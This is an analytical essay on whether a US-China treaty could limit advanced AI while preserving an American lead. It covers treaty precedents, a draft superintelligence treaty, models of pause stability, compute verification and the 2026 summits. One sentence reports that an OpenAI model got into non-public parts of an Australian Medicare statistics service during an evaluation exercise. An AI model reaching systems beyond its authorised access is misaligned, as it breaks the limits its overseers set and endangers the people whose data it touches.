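The ratio held for 14 years, though the competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. When a second treaty extended the limits to cruisers in 1930, Japanese officers who had always resented the ratio treated it as a national humiliation. They came to dominate the navy, and Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1931 made a war with the United States more likely. Japan then demanded parity, and the Americans and British refused. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was withdrawing,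 and the limits lapsed two years later.

Japan had signed the treaty when it expected to lose an open race, and left when its leaders wanted things they could not get with a smaller fleet. The United States had not built all the ships it was allowed, so its actual lead was smaller than the treaty permitted. Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty size until 1934.

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

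In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The plan would have led to a joint project, but it would have preserved the American monopoly until then.

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not think it fair to lock in one country's advantage. Moscow also had its own bomb project, which succeeded in 1949. It could therefore expect to do better by refusing, unlike Japan when it accepted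 naval limits in 1922.

China's position today is closer to the Soviet one. Its models are only months behind and it is building its own chip industry, so a treaty that locked in its present inferiority would have to offer it a lot in return.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, seems to show that an unequal bargain can last. It has 191 parties. It recognises five of them as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars the rest from acquiring nuclear weapons.

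In return, the treaty confirms the right of states without nuclear weapons to civilian nuclear technology and promises them help with it, if they accept inspections. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Each state also gained some assurance that its neighbours would stay without nuclear weapons, and West Germany and Japan, which could have built bombs, had American protection. The treaty was originally for 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

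Compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been good but incomplete. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The nuclear powers have not disarmed, which remains the other members' main complaint.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a poor model for preserving an American lead over China, because it gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same rights and did not preserve an American lead. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. An AI treaty modeled on the NPT would protect the joint lead of the United States and China over all other countries.

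### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal follows that pattern. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They want to halt dangerous progress, for decades if necessary, and accept losing the American lead as one of the drawbacks.

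The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. That is a third of what DeepSeek used to train its 2024 model V3, and a hundredth of the level at which China's draft export controls would apply. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs are unrestricted. Further training of existing models may use no more than 10^23 calculations.

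Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. This threshold fits the limits on training because 16 H100s working at a realistic rate need about a week to perform 10^22 calculations but two years to perform 10^24.

A treaty that limited only compute would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, two years from now a training run of 10^24 calculations could achieve what takes nine times as many today. The researchers therefore also propose banning research that would make general AI systems more capable. Monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list.

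Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to check how owners use their chips. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing owners to run finished models.

The draft uses export controls against countries that do not join. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but applications to export chips or chipmaking machines to non-members would face a presumption of denial. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, if those failed, other efforts to disrupt its work. As a member, China would help enforce controls much like those now aimed at it.

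The treaty would preserve more of the American lead than the proposal for it suggests. Companies could keep running their existing models, and American models would remain ahead because nobody could legally improve Chinese ones much. The United States would keep its larger stock of chips, though Chinese purchases could erode that advantage. Sales of chipmaking machines between members would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of EUV machines to China. China might refuse to sign without a promise of machines.

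Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready for such a treaty. They suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency.

### How long a pause could hold

A halt preserves the lead only while each side can respond to the other's cheating in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long that might last. The paper takes much of its scenario from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026) by the United States and China. Under Plan A, the two countries would pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

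In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up the leader's ideas. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

Call the gap 100 units, and suppose the follower covers 16.6 units a month, 13.2 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower does not arrive in six months. With half the gap left, diffusion supplies only 6.6 units a month, and near the end it supplies almost nothing. If *G* is the gap, *a* the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* the share that diffusion closes each month, catching up takes

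*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

With these numbers *T* is 12 months, twice the raw lead. The example simplifies Gan's full version, in which research speeds up as AI improves and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated that share by assuming a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time. Chinese developers use distillation, which makes a large share plausible, though better defences against it would reduce the share.

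The next part of the model covers whether both countries would keep to a pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own programme and both get 1.0. With a probability *p* of timely discovery, cheating has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is no better than the 2.5 from complying once *p* reaches about 32 percent.

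Suppose monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, and the other side has *w* months to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

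If a rival starts a secret project when the pause begins, the leader has 12 months to respond. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, as companies buy chips to serve customers. A secret project that starts later can use more chips, so it closes the same gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
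|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. Both countries would then rather race, even though neither has cheated and the gap between them has not changed.

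The date the agreement ends depends heavily on Gan's inputs, which are illustrative, not estimates. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. A one-month delay between discovering a breakout and restarting makes the agreement end earlier, at month 14.8. The assumed growth in compute is also faster than recent growth in chip sales, and slower growth would give the two countries more time.

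In the model, a breakout counts as a success once the follower passes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first if it resumes as scheduled after 36 months. How quickly the follower can pass the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could use it in a war.

The response time shrinks only because compute grows. A treaty that stopped compute from growing, as well as stopping model development, would prevent this but would sacrifice the chips' commercial value. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on chip production for this purpose. Plan A would let each country disable the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed.

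A larger lead also makes a pause easier to police. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring. Slowing the follower allows more time to respond. In the model, cutting the speed of its own research by 25 percent raises catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. Protecting research secrets could therefore help a treaty at least as much as denying chips.

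### When restraint serves self-interest

Gan's example assumes that the two countries would have equal shares of control after a race. A real leader would expect more than half. If it expected 60 percent, the follower would gain less by cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. In its model, each country chooses once whether to race or to pause. A country that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for both countries. The choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain the outcome is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

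If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, their formulas imply that two evenly matched countries will each pause, provided the other does, when catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Below that ratio, both race. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, it will pause whenever the follower does, but the follower will refuse unless catastrophe is at least about 3.7 times as bad as victory is good. The pause does not change the leader's odds, so the follower would be agreeing to a probable defeat.

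Sharing the benefits makes the follower easier to persuade. If the loser gets 30 percent of the value of winning, the follower's threshold falls from 3.7 to about 2.3. The NPT's offer of help with civilian technology is the same kind of bargain.

Two countries that both prefer a joint pause to a joint race may still race because neither trusts the other. Between evenly matched countries, this happens when catastrophe is between 1.6 and about 8.9 times as bad as victory is good. Each country would pause regardless of the other's choice only above that range.

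Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence is mainly open letters, American polls, and government actions from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. This evidence shows little about what China's leaders believe. Their model also leaves out repeated decisions, in which each country could respond to what the other had done.

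*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) does include such responses. In its model, two AI companies continually choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can be stable.

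If racing would raise both companies' profits by 20 percent a year, and moving only as fast as safety work allows would raise them by 10 percent, the slower pace is worth more to both once racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10 percent a year.

Restraint in this model does not preserve a lead. The leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a country that paused purely out of self-interest would let its rival close the gap, and keeping the lead would require a binding agreement that stopped the rival too. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

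### The case that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject a treaty altogether, arguing that even a perfect freeze on paper would end the American lead. They expect American courts and agencies to enforce the treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies can ignore it. In their view, China gains from anything that slows the leader because it is behind, and a treaty would let it catch up in secret while the United States stood still.

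Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI cannot be counted and capped as warheads can. The same model can write a legal brief, plan an online fraud and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. In their view, no treaty can effectively inspect or limit what countries compete for: computing time, trained models, talent and electricity. According to a footnote in their article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part containing this argument, from ideas developed in a conversation with one of the authors.

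They also argue from history. Germany openly broke the Treaty of Versailles, and nobody stopped it. The Soviet Union violated arms agreements that limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while a rival willing to cheat learned more. The Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s spread nuclear knowledge that some states later used for weapons. They conclude that the only workable policy is for the United States to deny technology to China and China's partners unilaterally, while pressing US allies to help.

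McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that checking whether a model complied with a treaty would require deep access to models, data and code, access that companies and governments would refuse because so much money and security depend on them.

Unequal enforcement is a strong objection to a treaty. An American company that broke the treaty would risk lawsuits, leaks and hearings in Congress, while a secret Chinese state project would face none of these. The treaty would need inspections good enough to make up for that difference.

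The historical record is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, because cheating has depended on how easily the other side could detect it. The Soviet Union ran a huge germ weapons programme in breach of a 1972 convention that had no inspections. But it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, with American inspectors present. Russia violated that treaty after the inspections had ended. The Treaty of Versailles failed even though the other powers knew about the violations, because they chose not to act.

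The claim that nobody can count AI's inputs also fits badly with the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer, which work only if officials can track chips and chipmaking machines. A treaty inspector allowed to enter data centres should find that easier than an American official trying to trace a shipment through Malaysia. Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors cannot tell from a model what its owner will use it for. This is a serious objection to a treaty against particular uses of AI, but a much weaker one to a limit on training or on the number of chips.

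### What inspectors could find

Inspectors would have to find the chips before they could check how they were being used. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. The evidence is best for the largest sites and includes an outside estimate of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

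Whether this is good enough depends on where the treaty sets its limit. If 16 H100s take two years to perform 10^24 calculations, a hidden site with 1,000 would take 12 days. The same site would need more than three years to perform 10^26. A limit near the present frontier is therefore much easier to verify than the low one in the draft treaty, but it also allows more dangerous systems.

The sceptics' best evidence is smuggling. If China obtained about 660,000 H100-equivalents illegally through 2025, many of its chips are missing from the exporters' records. A twentieth of the smuggled chips, working together, could perform 10^26 calculations in about five weeks. They would have to be either in one site large enough that intelligence services would have a good chance of finding it, or spread across many small sites, which would slow communication between the chips.

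Inspectors at declared sites would have to work out what the chips were doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users might disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Monitoring also cannot stop a small secret laboratory from developing better methods.

Engineers are working on ways to check a cluster without trusting its owner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could later compare the record with the work the owner declared. Controls built into the chips are further off. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that versions able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress.

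The treaty verification methods with a long record come from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the American-Soviet START treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Cameras and seals could show that a declared data centre was switched off, or that nobody had removed its chips, but not whether a chip in use was running a model for customers or training one.

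The United States and China have not tried such inspections on each other's data centres. In 2026 they agreed only on a channel for talks on AI safety (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and on the principle of human control over military AI. Neither side has explained how to apply that principle, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Researchers from China and Western countries have at least begun to study the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what the two governments could verify and where the limits lie.

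Inspection could shorten the American lead. Under the draft treaty, the developer of a monitored run would have to show its code and training data to international staff, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. In Gan's terms, this would increase diffusion, so China would need less time to catch up after a breakout. Counting chips and measuring electricity would reveal far fewer secrets, which makes a limit on compute safer for the leader than a limit on methods.

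## Denying technology and negotiating at the same time

The United States can deny China technology and negotiate with it at the same time, though it is less clear whether either strategy makes the other work better. In November 2026 the United States did both within a week. The Commerce Department announced its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, the same day President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen for talks that included AI safety.

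### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that they had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government at first issued no matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes.

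The two countries had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. The meeting achieved little, and the talks did not continue under the next US president. In November 2024, however, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

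Both governments put the new plan in writing after Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Their statements provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), though China's statement still called it AI.

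In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials there might take it for an attack, and a quick message from Washington through the incident channel could correct them. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after an alert.

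Most of what officials have since added does not appear in any text that both governments published. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

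China's written summary, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not present this as something Trump agreed to. It contains nothing about guardrails or military decisions.

| Commitment | Where it appears |
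|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' written statements, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements, September |
| AI to remain under human control | China's written summary, November, as Xi's view |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, 10 November, as an expectation |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's interview, 19 November |
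| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November |

Bessent's account of the military understanding also varies. In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" military actions. The first wording would forbid a drone that picks its own targets, while the second would probably allow it.

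The dialogue may not have met since September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials held AI talks just before the Washington summit. The governments seem to count those talks as a session of the dialogue, because their September statements promised a "next" exchange in November. As of 17 November they had still not announced a date for it, and by early December neither government appeared to have reported that it had taken place or produced any result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

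### Why the talks have produced so little

The export controls partly explain why the Geneva talks failed, because only the Chinese delegation had come to discuss them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

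Asia Society blames a more practical problem: in both governments, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the ones with authority. CAISI, the American testing centre, examines models only when companies volunteer them and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China has many ministries with an interest in AI but no agency with a clear mandate to evaluate the most advanced models. Asia Society expects building even a modest set of technical channels and confidence-building measures to take at least a year or two.

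If this is right, lifting the controls would not be enough to produce a working agreement, and one could still be reached with the controls in place. The Cold War supports the second point, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, all while CoCom's embargo was in force.

Singer thinks that narrow talks have a better chance now than in 2024 because China takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has run its own tests for such risks, and an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's. Singer would begin with testing methods, such as how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. Each side would withhold the specific prompts that extract sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. Such talks would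 reduce the United States' lead only slightly, but they would do nothing to preserve it.

### Controls as a bargaining chip

The United States could also offer to relax its controls in return for concessions from China, and there is a case for doing so soon. Epoch AI expects the hardware gap to widen until 2028 and perhaps narrow afterwards, so relief should be worth most to China during the next few years. If China will eventually make good chips itself, the United States could get much less for relaxing its controls later than it could now.

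The usual proposal is "chips for safety", in which China would promise stronger safety measures and Washington would allow it better chips. Singer says the United States should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024. One reason to agree is that China has its own motives to adopt these measures, since an AI-assisted attack on banks or a new pathogen would threaten China too. Another is that China could break its promise and keep the chips. By the earlier estimate, three million H200s would shorten the American lead by about a year, and they would keep working for years after a breach.

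China has other things to offer, above all rare earths, which it used to get looser chip controls in 2025. According to ABC News, the White House was still working more than a year later to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels". Even full delivery would only have restored what the United States was buying before the dispute.

A concession of the right size is also hard to find. Washington already allows H200 sales to China, and Bessent notes that few orders have come. Beijing would surely value EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory more, but those would help it build an industry that no later American government could take away.

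Access to rented chips might be a better thing to trade. Moonshot's fears about losing its data centres abroad suggest that Chinese developers value this access highly. The bureau could restore it for companies that accepted inspection of their training runs, and withdraw it within days if they cheated. This would carry some risk, because China would keep any model it had already trained, but the chips would stay outside China.

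Bargaining with the controls also causes problems with allies. Chatham House criticises recent administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or trade, and says the resulting policy changes make it hard for suppliers such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The Dutch government would find it much harder to justify ASML's lost sales if Washington relaxed its own controls in return for soybean purchases.

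### A lead as the rival's reason to sign

The United States could use its lead to persuade China to accept an agreement, instead of trading the lead away. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes a version of this strategy, which he calls "entente". A coalition of democracies would first secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use the resulting advantage to gain military superiority, and would offer any country that supported it a share in the benefits of AI, so that more and more countries joined. Its adversaries would eventually be isolated and would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

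The plan is multilateral in both senses, one after the other. Allies first impose controls against the rival, then bring it into an agreement on the coalition's terms.

It depends on China being unable to do better alone, and on China not attacking while the advantage grows. China must also believe that it will get its share. Let *w* be what continued competition is worth to China, *s* the value of the benefits on offer, and *p* the probability that the coalition keeps its word. China gains by signing only if

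*p* × *s* > *w*.

If competing is worth 40 to China and it is 90 percent sure of receiving benefits worth 50, it signs, because the offer is worth 45. If the coalition's lead then grows until competing is worth only 15, China might think it only 25 percent likely that such a dominant coalition would keep sharing the benefits. The offer is then worth 12.5, less than competing, so China refuses. A bigger lead therefore makes China more willing to sign only if the coalition's promise remains believable, which would require commitments like those Patell and Guest propose.

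At present *w* is probably high, since China's best models are only months behind. The United States may not want an agreement much either. Its lead might make China more willing to negotiate, but it also gives the United States a reason not to. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, objected to the entente soon after Amodei's essay appeared. He argued that nobody could win such a race because nobody knows how to control the kind of AI it would produce. Amodei's plan assumes that the coalition can hurry and still stay in control, an assumption Katzke and Futerman also attack.

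Pressure has helped to produce an agreement before. In December 1979 NATO decided both to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived in November 1983. They returned in 1985 and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. The change of Soviet leader in 1985 was also a major reason for the agreement. The treaty abolished the missiles on both sides, so NATO got its agreement by giving up its deployment, whereas the entente is supposed to produce an agreement that leaves the coalition ahead.

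### A coalition that limits itself

A group of countries could accept limits on its own AI and deny chips to countries that do not. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 works this way for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members cut their own production and banned trade in the chemicals with non-members. As more countries joined, staying outside became more costly. Poorer members also received money to help them comply, and every country eventually joined.

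The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would treat non-members similarly, but it assumes that China is a member from the start. If China stayed outside, the coalition would be relying on its lead to give it time for safety work. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to copy as it catches up. Controls that slowed the follower's own research by a quarter would raise that to 13.5 months. Denying technology therefore makes a pause less risky, but the pause still uses up the lead unless China agrees to stop as well.

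China would also be harder to pressure through exclusion than most countries. A small country cut off from ozone-damaging chemicals had few other sources, but China has its own chip industry and AI developers. The threat would work much better on countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which buy nearly all their AI chips abroad.

Limits on American companies would make it easier to ask allies for sacrifices and would answer part of China's complaint that controls merely protect American dominance. But China objects even to much looser groups. When the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised "closed, exclusive" circles, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026). The more immediate obstacle is in Washington. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails,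 Trump also said he would not allow strong rules meant to hold the technology back, according to BigGo Finance.

### What a law does to negotiators

The defence bill now before Congress would write some of the controls into law. ChinaTalk argues that this would help American negotiators, because China would gain nothing by pressing them for concessions the law forbids. Bessent has made the same point about a different bill. He told Congress that, as the lead negotiator on economic matters, he finds it useful to say that he is "happy to refer things to the Hill".

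One of two precedents ChinaTalk cites is the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration, although the administration wanted better relations with Moscow. Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975, and Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, which the amendment's sponsors wanted to increase, fell by about a third that year. ChinaTalk understates this reaction when it says that the measure caused little blowback because it came from Congress. The law also continued to apply to Russia until 2012, after it had stopped serving its purpose.

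The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 is a better example. After President Carter recognised the government in Beijing, Congress responded with a law that provides for the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan. Such sales have continued under every president since. But the act sets no quantities, so presidents could still bargain over them. In 1982 President Reagan told Beijing that he intended to reduce the sales gradually.

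How much a legal floor on chip controls helps depends on the deal a president would otherwise make. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who says that larger Chinese farm purchases could benefit Trump politically after his party's losses in agricultural states. Those purchases would not help preserve an AI lead, so a law that stopped him from trading Blackwell chips for them would protect that lead. The same law would also block a good deal, such as one that exchanged chips for verified limits on training.

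A law also makes it harder to end a dispute like the one over rare earths in 2025, because a president could not relax controls that Congress had made mandatory. ChinaTalk accepts that China might restrict rare earths regardless of who passed the law. It also expects that the administration could have some leeway in enforcing the act. Using that leeway would be the worst kind of concession, because Congress and the allies might not know the president had made it.

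Jackson–Vanik offered a partial solution by letting the president waive the restriction for countries that moved towards free emigration. China received a waiver every year from 1980 until the United States made normal tariffs permanent in 2001. Congress could similarly forbid sales of the best chips unless the president certified that China had accepted particular limits and inspections. Negotiators would then have minimum terms to hold to and something to offer, and China would know what it had to do to buy the chips. The OVERWATCH Act's conditions for selling weaker chips concern American supply and unauthorised users, so they give China no reason to limit its own AI.

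### Agreements without the two leaders

Other countries have begun to make their own agreements. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

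Governments outside the United States and China have little to limit, because about 82 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to those two countries. The companies' signatures matter more, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, which brings in some of the most advanced American developers without the US government's participation. If the companies work out when to send an alert and what it should contain, Washington and Beijing could use the same definitions for their incident channel, which still has none. The call cannot preserve an American lead or slow the race, since a signatory that held back would have no assurance that Google or a Chinese developer would do the same.
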